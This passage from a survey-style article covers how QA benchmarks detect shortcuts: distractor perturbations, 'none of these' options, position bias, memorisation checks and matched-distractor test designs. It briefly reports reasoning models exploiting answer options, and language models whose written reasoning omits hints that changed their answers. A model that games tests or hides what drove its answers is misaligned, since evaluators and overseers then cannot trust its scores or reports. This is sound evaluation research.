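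The 2016 test gave every solver the same replacement words from a web search. This test kept the original options, and the program chose the extra ones by testing them on Aristo itself, so they could target any weakness it had. But retraining gave Aristo practice with such options, and it may have learned to recognise the kind that the program tended to pick. The 10% that remained after retraining shows that Aristo still had blind spots, but not whether word association caused them.

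One of Aristo's ordinary mistakes does look like word association. Asked for the best unit for distances between Earth and other solar systems, it chose astronomical units over light years. Its search had found one sentence saying that people often measure distances to the stars in light years, and another saying that distances in the solar system are in astronomical units. But the search had found good support for the right answer in only four of 30 sampled failures, and had found none in 57% of them.

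### Distractors at a known distance

In *What Does My QA Model Know?*, Richardson and Sabharwal (2019) controlled how close the wrong options were to the right one. They generated questions from WordNet, which arranges concepts from general to specific. One question gives the sentence "The toddler could count" and asks what counting is a type of. The answer is reciting, and the distractors include spelling, which WordNet lists directly under reciting, and misspelling, which is one level further down.

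These distractors are similar in meaning to the right answer, unlike the 2016 distractors, which were similar to the question in word use. Models based on BERT and RoBERTa and trained on science exams did well on many of the new questions without further training, but their accuracy fell noticeably when the distractors were harder.

Accuracy also fell when the right answer was further from the concept in the question. On questions that asked for a kind of something, such as a kind of arrival, the best model's accuracy dropped by 8–15% when the answer was two levels below the concept instead of one. It dropped by 14–44% when the researchers marked all the questions about a concept as a group, so that isolated correct answers counted for little. The models often answered one question about a concept correctly but got related questions wrong.

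### No modern version of the 2016 test

No published study appears to have tested a recent language model on the kind of options used in 2016, which were mostly of the wrong type but strongly associated with the question. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) is related, but an option's popularity is different from its association with the question.

Researchers may have avoided options of the wrong type because such options make questions easy. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) turned open questions into multiple-choice ones, at first by borrowing wrong options from other questions. For a question about a European country, none of the borrowed options was a place, so a model could reject them all without knowing the answer. The researchers therefore wrote a second set that fitted the question. Some published benchmark questions have the same flaw. Zotos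 and colleagues print one from the science collection SciQ that asks which type of tree is dominant in temperate forests. The options are fungus, vines, deciduous and shrubs, and only "deciduous" describes a type of tree.

The closest result for a recent model comes from *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026), a study of the exam for Ukrainian appeal-court judges. For 197 questions, Ovcharov replaced the wrong options with correct answers to other questions on the same area of law, matched for type and length. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 74.6%, a chance-corrected drop of about 8%. This isn't comparable to the PMI solver's 50% drop in 2016, because Ovcharov didn't choose the new options for their association with the question. In a variant, Ovcharov did choose them by similarity to the question, but the three wrong options then resembled one another,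 which made the right one stand out.

### Up to a hundred options

Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, increased the number of options much further than the Aristo team. Their task was Korean spelling and spacing. Each question had one sentence with an error, and the model had to find it among correct sentences. They used 30 faulty sentences and tested each one 1,000 times at every size, with a new selection and order of distractors each time. These are the results with the harder set of distractors:

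| Model | Accuracy, 4 options | Accuracy, 100 options | Share of answers in the first 20 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 85.7% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% | 16% |
| A.X-4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% | 8% |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 92.6% | 21.2% | 71% |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 81.2% | 14.0% | 64% |

Lee and Son conclude that a high score with few options can overstate a model's competence. However, even a model that used no shortcuts would lose accuracy as options were added, since each one is another chance to make a mistake. If the right answer beats each distractor independently with probability *p*, accuracy with *N* options is *p* to the power *N* − 1. Gemini 3 Pro's 98.8% with three distractors implies a *p* of 99.6%, which would give 67% accuracy with 99 distractors, but it scored 85.7%. The other four models also did better than predicted, probably in part because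 their errors were concentrated on a few difficult sentences.

The last column is better evidence of a shortcut. The right answer was equally likely to be anywhere in the list, so about 20% of a model's answers should fall in the first 20 positions. HyperCLOVA X Think and EXAONE 4.0 mostly chose from the start of the list, while the Gemini models spread their answers much more evenly.

Long prompts can also lower a model's accuracy, so Lee and Son added irrelevant text to the same questions. For the Gemini models and A.X-4.0, accuracy with 100 options varied by less than 14 points across eight kinds of padding, which suggests that length wasn't the main cause of their errors. HyperCLOVA X Think's accuracy varied by 47 points when the distractors were easy, so its low scores may be partly due to long or unfamiliar text.

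### When the right answer is "none of these"

An option such as "none of these" can replace a wrong option or the right one. Only replacing a wrong option is an answer perturbation in the strict sense, because replacing the right one changes which answer is right.

Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, tested open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on questions where "None of these" replaced either a wrong option or the right one. Replacing a wrong option slightly raised most models' accuracy on three of four benchmarks, while replacing the right option substantially lowered accuracy on the same three. The phrase itself therefore did little harm, but the models had trouble when they had to reject every specific answer.

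The exception was MUSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories, where accuracy rose when "None of these" was right. Kodavali and Singh found that when a question had only two or three options, the models tended to choose "None of these" regardless of the other options, and this bias produced the higher score.

Replacing a wrong option with "All of the above" caused a different error. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly attributed an absorption line to cold atomic gas in the Milky Way. After the change, it chose "All of the above", even though that meant attributing the line to both cold and warm gas.

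Studies with other models also found large losses when "none of these" was right:

- *None of the Others* (2025) reports relative drops from 10% to 92.5%, depending on the model. Some models scored below random guessing.
- *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) found that accuracy fell from about 63.2% to 28.5%. Fine-tuning raised it to 57.7%.
- *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* used 68 medical questions that clinicians had checked. Six models lost between 8.8 and 38.2 points. The most robust fell from 92.6% to 83.8%.

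*None of the Others* treats the drop mainly as a sign of memorisation. A model that has memorised the text of the right option can't recognise the answer once that text is removed. But a model that picks the most plausible available option would also fail, even on a question it had never seen. The paper also suggests that the drop occurs partly because models learn from ordinary exams that "none of the others" is seldom right. The recovery after fine-tuning fits this explanation, although the training may also have taught the model to choose the phrase more often.

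In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) added a "none of the above" option to every question and made it the right answer in one out of *k* questions, where *k* is the number of options. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose it 58% of the time when it was right and about 6% of the time when it was wrong. The model rarely chose the option by mistake, but it often chose a wrong answer when "none of the above" was right.

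### Longer options

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Generalization*, changed the length of the options. In their illustration, the option "Paris" becomes "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine", which adds nothing relevant to a question about the capital of France. GPT-4o did the rewriting. These are some of the scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge:

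| Model | Original options | Right option longer | One wrong option longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3% | 89.0% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.4% | 94.1% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.8% | 93.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 89.7% | 83.3% |

The smallest model appears to have relied heavily on the length of the options, while GPT-4o lost only 1.9 points when a wrong option was longer. The gains are harder to interpret than the losses, because GPT-4o had the right answer when it rewrote the options and could have added a subtle hint. People who checked 100 rewritten questions found a problem in only one.

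A preference for long options doesn't necessarily help on a real exam. On the Ukrainian judges' exam, always choosing the longest option scores 27.8%, barely above guessing.

Zhao and colleagues also kept the model from comparing options by splitting each question into two statements, one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer, and asking it to judge each as true or false. Guessing gets both right 25% of the time, the same as on a four-option question. GPT-4o's score fell from 84.7% to 59.5%. This suggests that having the options side by side had helped considerably, perhaps because a model can choose the best option even when it cannot reliably judge whether that option is true.

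The third change replaced irrelevant nouns, such as people's names, in school mathematics problems, which lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 86.7% to 79.5%. This is oversensitivity, but the problems had no answer options, so the result is not evidence about the effect of distractors.

### Hints that another answer is right

A tester can also leave the options as they are and add a hint that favours one of them. Jawad and Caragea (2026) used such hints in *CaliDist* to estimate how far to trust a model's answer. They tested six models on seven classification tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. After a model answered, they ran the question again with hints for the labels it hadn't chosen. Some hints were assertions ("Wikipedia claims the answer is …"), some questions ("Do you think the answer could be …?"), and others misleading sentences within the text.

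If there are *k* hints, the instability of the answer is

*μ* = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₖ)/*k*

where *c*ⱼ is the model's confidence in its new answer if hint *j* changed the answer, and 0 if it didn't. Answers with a *μ* of 0.2 or less were often right more than 80–90% of the time, and accuracy fell sharply as *μ* rose. The method combines *μ* with the change in the model's confidence, and lowers its stated confidence when the answer is unstable. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 23% to 7%.

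This makes instability a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show that misleading hints cause errors. When the model's first answer is wrong, one of the other labels is right, and switching to that label after a hint corrects the error. With only two labels, every hint that follows a wrong answer points to the right label.

A model may also change its answer simply because the prompt is different, so measuring the effect of a hint requires a comparison with neutral text. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), which tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among others, collected the responses needed to calculate how often such changes occur, but didn't report the rate.

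### Telling the causes apart

A model may score lower after the options change because of how the new options are associated with the question. The drop may also come from a preference for certain answer positions, or from losing a way to eliminate wrong answers or a memorised answer. Ovcharov developed useful checks for some of these causes by hiding the question text.

Ovcharov measured position preference by putting the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. Let *q*₁ to *q*₄ be the rates at which a model chooses each position. If the model ignores the options' content, its accuracy with the right answer in position *j* is *q*ⱼ. The four rates add to 1, so its average accuracy across the four positions is 25%, however strong its preference.

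Sonnet 4.6 strongly favored the last position. Without the question, it scored 12.2% when the right answer came first and 65.0% when it came last. Its average of about 36% was above chance, so it was also using the content of the options. GPT-5.6 scored about 50% in every position. Replacing the Latin letter labels with Cyrillic letters or numbers changed accuracy by less than three percentage points.

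Ordinary shuffling is a weaker check because it can miss a model's preference for certain answer positions. If the right answers are already spread evenly over the positions, the gains and losses from shuffling cancel out, and average accuracy stays about the same even when the preference is strong. *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) shuffled the options in a set of medical questions and found that each model's accuracy changed by less than one point on average, but this doesn't by itself rule out such a preference.

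A model's preference for one answer position can also be mistaken for knowledge. When Llama 3.1 8B took the judges' exam without the questions, it answered "A" 92% of the time. "A" was correct for 29% of the questions, and the model scored 29.2%, which seems better than guessing.

To check for memorisation, Ovcharov hid a wrong option and asked the model to reproduce it. Examiners invent the wording of wrong options, so a model can't work it out from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close to the original wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, which suggests that some of the exam was in their training data. But when given only the options, they did no better on those questions than on the others. A similar check on the questions in a "none of these" test would show whether accuracy falls mainly on memorised questions.

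The information these models use in the options isn't always a shortcut. In one question about what a person under 14 may do independently, the right option is "minor everyday transactions" and a wrong one is "various everyday transactions". Someone who knows Ukrainian law might recognise the correct phrase without seeing the question. On a Swiss law exam with options like "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% without the questions, slightly below chance.

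Answer options can contain superficial clues to the correct answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy on MMMU Pro, a ten-option test about images, from the options alone. The paper adds that a model doesn't necessarily use such clues when it can also see the question.

None of these checks isolates the effect of word association. A suitable test would give each question two sets of wrong options, matched for type, length and familiarity, with only one set strongly associated with the question's words. This would make it much easier to attribute any difference in accuracy between the sets to association.

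### Small models, large models and reasoning

Small models are a poor guide to the strongest ones, and the direction of the difference depends on the test. Larger models were less affected by option length, and Gemini 3 Pro lost far less than the weaker models with 100 options. But strong models are often better at answering without the question. Ovcharov removed the exam questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone. On the 8,128 that remained, Haiku scored 20.4%, while these were the scores of some other models:

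| Model | Accuracy without the question | Above what its position preference would earn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 26.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 24.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 10.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 8.1 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.7% | −0.3 points |

A stronger model may therefore still find shortcuts in a benchmark that was filtered with a weaker one. ARC had a similar limitation, because its filter removed only questions that two particular solvers could answer.

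Reasoning before answering might help a model work out the answer or exploit the options. Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they had to answer without them, though strict marking of free answers may explain some of this gap. When the questions were hidden, the weakest reasoning model outscored the best non-reasoning model, and Qwen3 32B scored 13 points above chance.

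That comparison involves different models, which may differ in more than whether they reason. When the same model is tested with and without reasoning, reasoning seems to help mainly with the question itself. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) made this comparison across 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Reasoning improved accuracy on complete questions in 27 of them, but on options alone in only 15. Ovcharov found much the same with Sonnet 4.6. Asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 73.8% to 80.5% with the question and from 34.3% to 38.8% without it, though the second gain was small enough to be due to chance.

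Answer options can interfere with reasoning. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on what characters in a story believe. Reasoning models often looked for reasons to support one of the options instead of working through the story, and they did substantially better when the researchers removed the options. Removing them lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 55.7% to 51.0% when it ran without reasoning.

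## What can a perturbation test show, and what can it not?

If a system's accuracy falls when someone changes the wrong options, word association is only one possible cause. To conclude that the system used it as a shortcut, a tester needs three things to be true:

1. The right answer is still right, and no other option has become right.
2. The change doesn't mislead people who know the subject.
3. Nothing relevant has changed except how strongly the wrong options are associated with the question's words.

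The 2016 test nearly met the first condition, but it had no human scores, and its new options usually differed from the old ones in type as well as association.

### Checking the answer and the readers

The first two conditions are hard to check when experts disagree about the answer. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) tested language models on medical triage cases and on versions rewritten in, for example, an uncertain tone. The researchers counted only cases where most clinicians gave the same verdict on both versions. On one task, GPT-4o's accuracy on these cases fell from 96.0% to 86.6% after the rewriting.

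The clinicians seemed to do better on the rewritten cases than on the full original set. This gain disappeared when the original scores were recalculated using only the cases that had been rewritten.

Large tests often rely on automatic checks. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses a language model to check, for most kinds of alteration, that the altered text still implies the original. Such checks can be wrong, so it helps to inspect a sample by hand. Researchers inspected 200 questions with machine-written distractors for *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), a test of matching idioms across languages, and found that only 163 had four options of the intended types.

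### Other reasons for a drop

An unfamiliar format can lower a score. *Fine-Tuned Thoughts* (2025) reports that small models did much worse on reworded questions about industrial machinery. But the rewording also moved the answer options in front of the question, so the new wording may not explain the whole drop.

The new question may also be harder. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that changing the numbers in a mathematics problem is a good check for memorisation but also changes the mathematics. Replacing a wrong option can similarly change a question's difficulty. If July replaces December in the daylight question, the answer is still June, but July's days are nearly as long. A system could then fail because it lacks precise enough information about day length.

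Sometimes a change makes a model favour one answer whatever the question. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed all the nouns from pairs of sentences and asked models whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. On a collection of pairs called MNLI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the altered pairs, compared with 52% of the originals. Measured by ordinary accuracy, it kept 22% of its performance above chance. When the researchers corrected for its preference for that answer, it kept 49%.

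The size of a drop also depends on how hard the tester searched for damaging distractors. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) compares choosing the most damaging irrelevant sentence for each question with choosing one at random, choosing one of middling effect, or using the same sentence throughout. The damage grew as the selection favored damaging sentences more strongly. AddSent's scores also depend on this kind of search, because AddSent keeps the most damaging of several sentences.

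### When accuracy doesn't fall

A small drop in performance may mean only that the test left the shortcut intact. Crowd workers who wrote MNLI's contradictions often used words such as "not" and "never", so a model can guess many answers from the second sentence alone. Removing the nouns leaves these clues in place. Without the nouns, all systems that answered without first reasoning kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI, a collection designed to have fewer such clues.

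To rule out memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. They compared 168 pairs in MNLI's style with 148 that avoided its best-known clues:

| Words removed | Performance kept, MNLI style | Performance kept, without clues |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Everything except nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

When the nouns were removed, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on pairs in the other style. In the seven models also tested with words like "not" removed, the advantage reversed. A tester who removed only nouns might have concluded that the models were robust, when part of their success came from clues that the test left in place. The evidence has some weaknesses, since most pairs had only one checker from a group of fourteen volunteers, and the two styles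 also differed in length.

Every model scored at least 93% on the complete pairs without the clues, so the models didn't necessarily need them. A model can be capable of the intended reasoning and still use a shortcut when one is available.

Prior knowledge can also keep a score high. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave six models yes-or-no questions about biomedicine without the passages meant to provide the evidence. The models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance, most likely because their training had already covered many of the answers.

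### Matching the distractors

A better test would compare a system's accuracy with two sets of wrong options that differ only in how strongly they are associated with the question's words.

For the daylight question, the strongly associated set might be March, September and November. American clocks change in March and November, so both months often appear near "daylight", and "September" often appears near "New York" because of the 2001 attacks. The weakly associated set might be April, February and October. All six are months, so a system can't rule any of them out by answer type, and the two sets are about equally far from June. A tester would need to confirm the associations with counts from a large body of text and allow for "march" also being a verb.

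Matching words for frequency matters because a system may favour or avoid common words in general. A careful tester would match familiarity separately, because familiar ideas can be rare in text. Zotos and colleagues cite research showing that texts mention "yellow banana" less often than "green banana", because people rarely state what everyone knows.

One way to match the words exactly is to use each distractor twice. A picture-naming experiment in *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study* (2024) paired each of 90 pictures with a distracting word from the same category, then reassigned the same 90 words to unrelated pictures. Word length and frequency were therefore the same in both conditions. A question-answering test could reuse distractors in the same way by swapping wrong options between questions that need the same type of answer.

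Some items won't have a suitable match. *Procedural Exposure Bias in Skill-Augmented Language Model Agents* (2026) found control words of equal frequency for only 128 of 165 cases. A fair comparison uses only the cases that have both versions.

A control can change the result considerably. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) adapts a human memory test in which people read a list such as "bed, rest, dream" and often falsely remember seeing "sleep". With part of its memory disabled, the model Falcon-H1-7B wrongly reported seeing the associated word 99% of the time and an unrelated word 18% of the time. Association therefore accounts for about 81 percentage points of the error, and a general tendency to say "yes" accounts for the rest.

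### A worked example

Suppose a tester makes ten strongly associated and ten weakly associated versions of each of five questions. For question *i*, let *d*ᵢ be the system's accuracy on the weakly associated versions minus its accuracy on the strongly associated ones. The effect of association is the average of *d*ᵢ over the five questions. The results below are invented.

| Question | Right with weak association | Right with strong association | Difference, *d*ᵢ |
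|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 |
| **Average** | **74%** | **54%** | **0.2** |

Association lowers this system's accuracy by 20 points. If the system got four of the five questions right with their original options, its total drop would be 26 points, from 80% to 54%. Without the weakly associated versions, a researcher would attribute all 26 points to association, although six came from simply replacing the options.

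If the 100 answers were independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be about 18 points, and the result would be statistically significant. But the answers come from only five questions, two of which account for nearly all of the effect. Each question should therefore count as one observation. The five differences have a standard deviation of 23 points, so the standard error is 23/√5, or about 10 points. With so few observations, the 95% margin is about 29 points, so the effect could easily be zero.

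With 200 questions and the same spread of differences, the margin would shrink to about three points.

The chance-corrected drop is the fall from the weakly associated score, divided by that score's margin over chance. With four options, chance is 25%, so the corrected drop is (74 − 54)/(74 − 25), or 41%.

A reliable difference would show that association affected the system's choices. It wouldn't show that the system's right answers came from association, since a system might have learned that June has the longest days and still sometimes choose a strongly associated word. Another check would use three wrong options, one strongly associated and two weakly associated. If association causes the errors, the system should choose the strongly associated option in well over a third of them.

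### A matched test with documents

In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar design to text in the prompt. They asked 270 questions about long documents and added two or four distractors, which were other documents that didn't contain the answer. Related distractors were on the same topic as the source. Unrelated distractors were taken from other questions, where they had served as related distractors.

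| Model | Source only | Two related | Two unrelated | Four related | Four unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3% | 73.7% | 76.7% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 73.3% | 72.6% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

GPT-5 mini lost 5.6 points with four related documents and 1.5 points with unrelated ones, so the related topic accounts for about four points of the loss. Across both sizes, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 2% of the time.

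The other two models each did slightly better with related documents in one of their two comparisons. Luo and colleagues ran each test only once, and the related documents made the prompts about 11% longer with two documents and about 6% longer with four. The effect of topic is therefore small and uncertain, and it may not be due to word association alone.

### Can a different dataset reveal a shortcut?

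Researchers often run an out-of-distribution test, which uses a dataset from another source, instead of altering questions. They expect a model that relies on shortcuts to do badly on it. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked this expectation in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, using popular reading models trained on SQuAD.

One study measured how much models rely on each of five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to the question's words or choosing whichever name of the right type appears first in the passage. For each shortcut, it split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't. A model's reliance on the shortcut is its relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second.

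They then ranked the models by average reliance and by score on each dataset, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. τ is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The last column gives the average reliance of a RoBERTa-Large model trained on each dataset.

| Dataset | Agreement with the reliance ranking (τ) | Reliance after training on it |
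|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD itself | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

The models ranked in much the same order on TriviaQA, AdversarialQA and NewsQA as on the direct measure of reliance. Rankings on SearchQA and NaturalQuestions matched that order far less closely than rankings on ordinary SQuAD questions did. Even when a dataset's ranking matched well overall, the wrong model could come first. T5-Large came first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but its average reliance was 4.7%, compared with 3.6% for ELECTRA-Large.

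One likely reason is that different datasets contain the same shortcuts, so a model can use them on the new test and still score well. Unusual formats may also have affected the results. For example, SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections, and a model may do badly because it wasn't trained on passages with them.

The direct measure has limits too. Questions that a shortcut can't solve may just be harder, and the measure covers only shortcuts that researchers have already identified. Shinoda and colleagues found that models learned a mixture of shortcuts, so a model that passes a test for one may still depend on another.

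### Average and consistent accuracy

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a system answers similar questions consistently. Suppose two systems each answer 75% of questions correctly on a test made up of groups of four similar questions. One gets three right in every group. The other gets all four right in three-quarters of the groups and none in the rest. If a group counts only when all four answers are right, the first system scores 0% and the second 75%.

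*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of scoring to test 18 models on 544 prompts that most people should find easy. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related tasks. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

The five best models answered 96–98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to answer every variant in a family correctly across repeated tries, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. With several chances, they could solve every family, so their failures came more from inconsistency than from a complete lack of ability.

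Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. The most common errors were misjudging a position or direction in an image and miscounting objects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. The exam therefore measures consistency but provides little evidence about word association. Its scores also don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because each prompt family started from a prompt that at least one of five models had got wrong.

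Consistent scoring would be useful in a test with matched distractors, where a question could count as correct only if the system answered it correctly with both kinds of wrong options. The chance level would be lower, since a system guessing independently among four options gets two versions right about 6% of the time and four versions right about 0.4%. Consistent scores also tend to fall as the number of versions grows, so they are comparable only between tests that use the same number.

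### Looking at how a system chose

Without running a perturbation test, a person can see what one of the 2016 solvers based a single answer on by looking at the PMI solver's association scores, the IR solver's best-matching sentence or TableILP's support graph.

A language model's answer doesn't have to depend on its written reasoning, though that reasoning may look like a support graph. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version that takes questions the model had answered correctly, adds hints suggesting a wrong answer, and counts only the cases where the model switches to that answer. The score is the share of those cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

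*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) tested 15 open models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters, using cues about what a user would prefer. The cues were either direct summaries or raw material such as emails, and appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output. All 15 models mentioned tailoring their answer more often when the cue was a direct summary, and more often when it was in the user's message. An association learned in training is probably even harder to detect from what a model mentions, because the prompt may contain no cue to mention.

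A model's reasoning may mention a cue without explaining the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B gave the answer suggested by a cue 37% of the time without seeing the cue and 95% after seeing it. The researchers also measured how much each step of its reasoning affected the answer. When the cue was present, usually none of the steps had much effect, even the steps that mentioned the cue.
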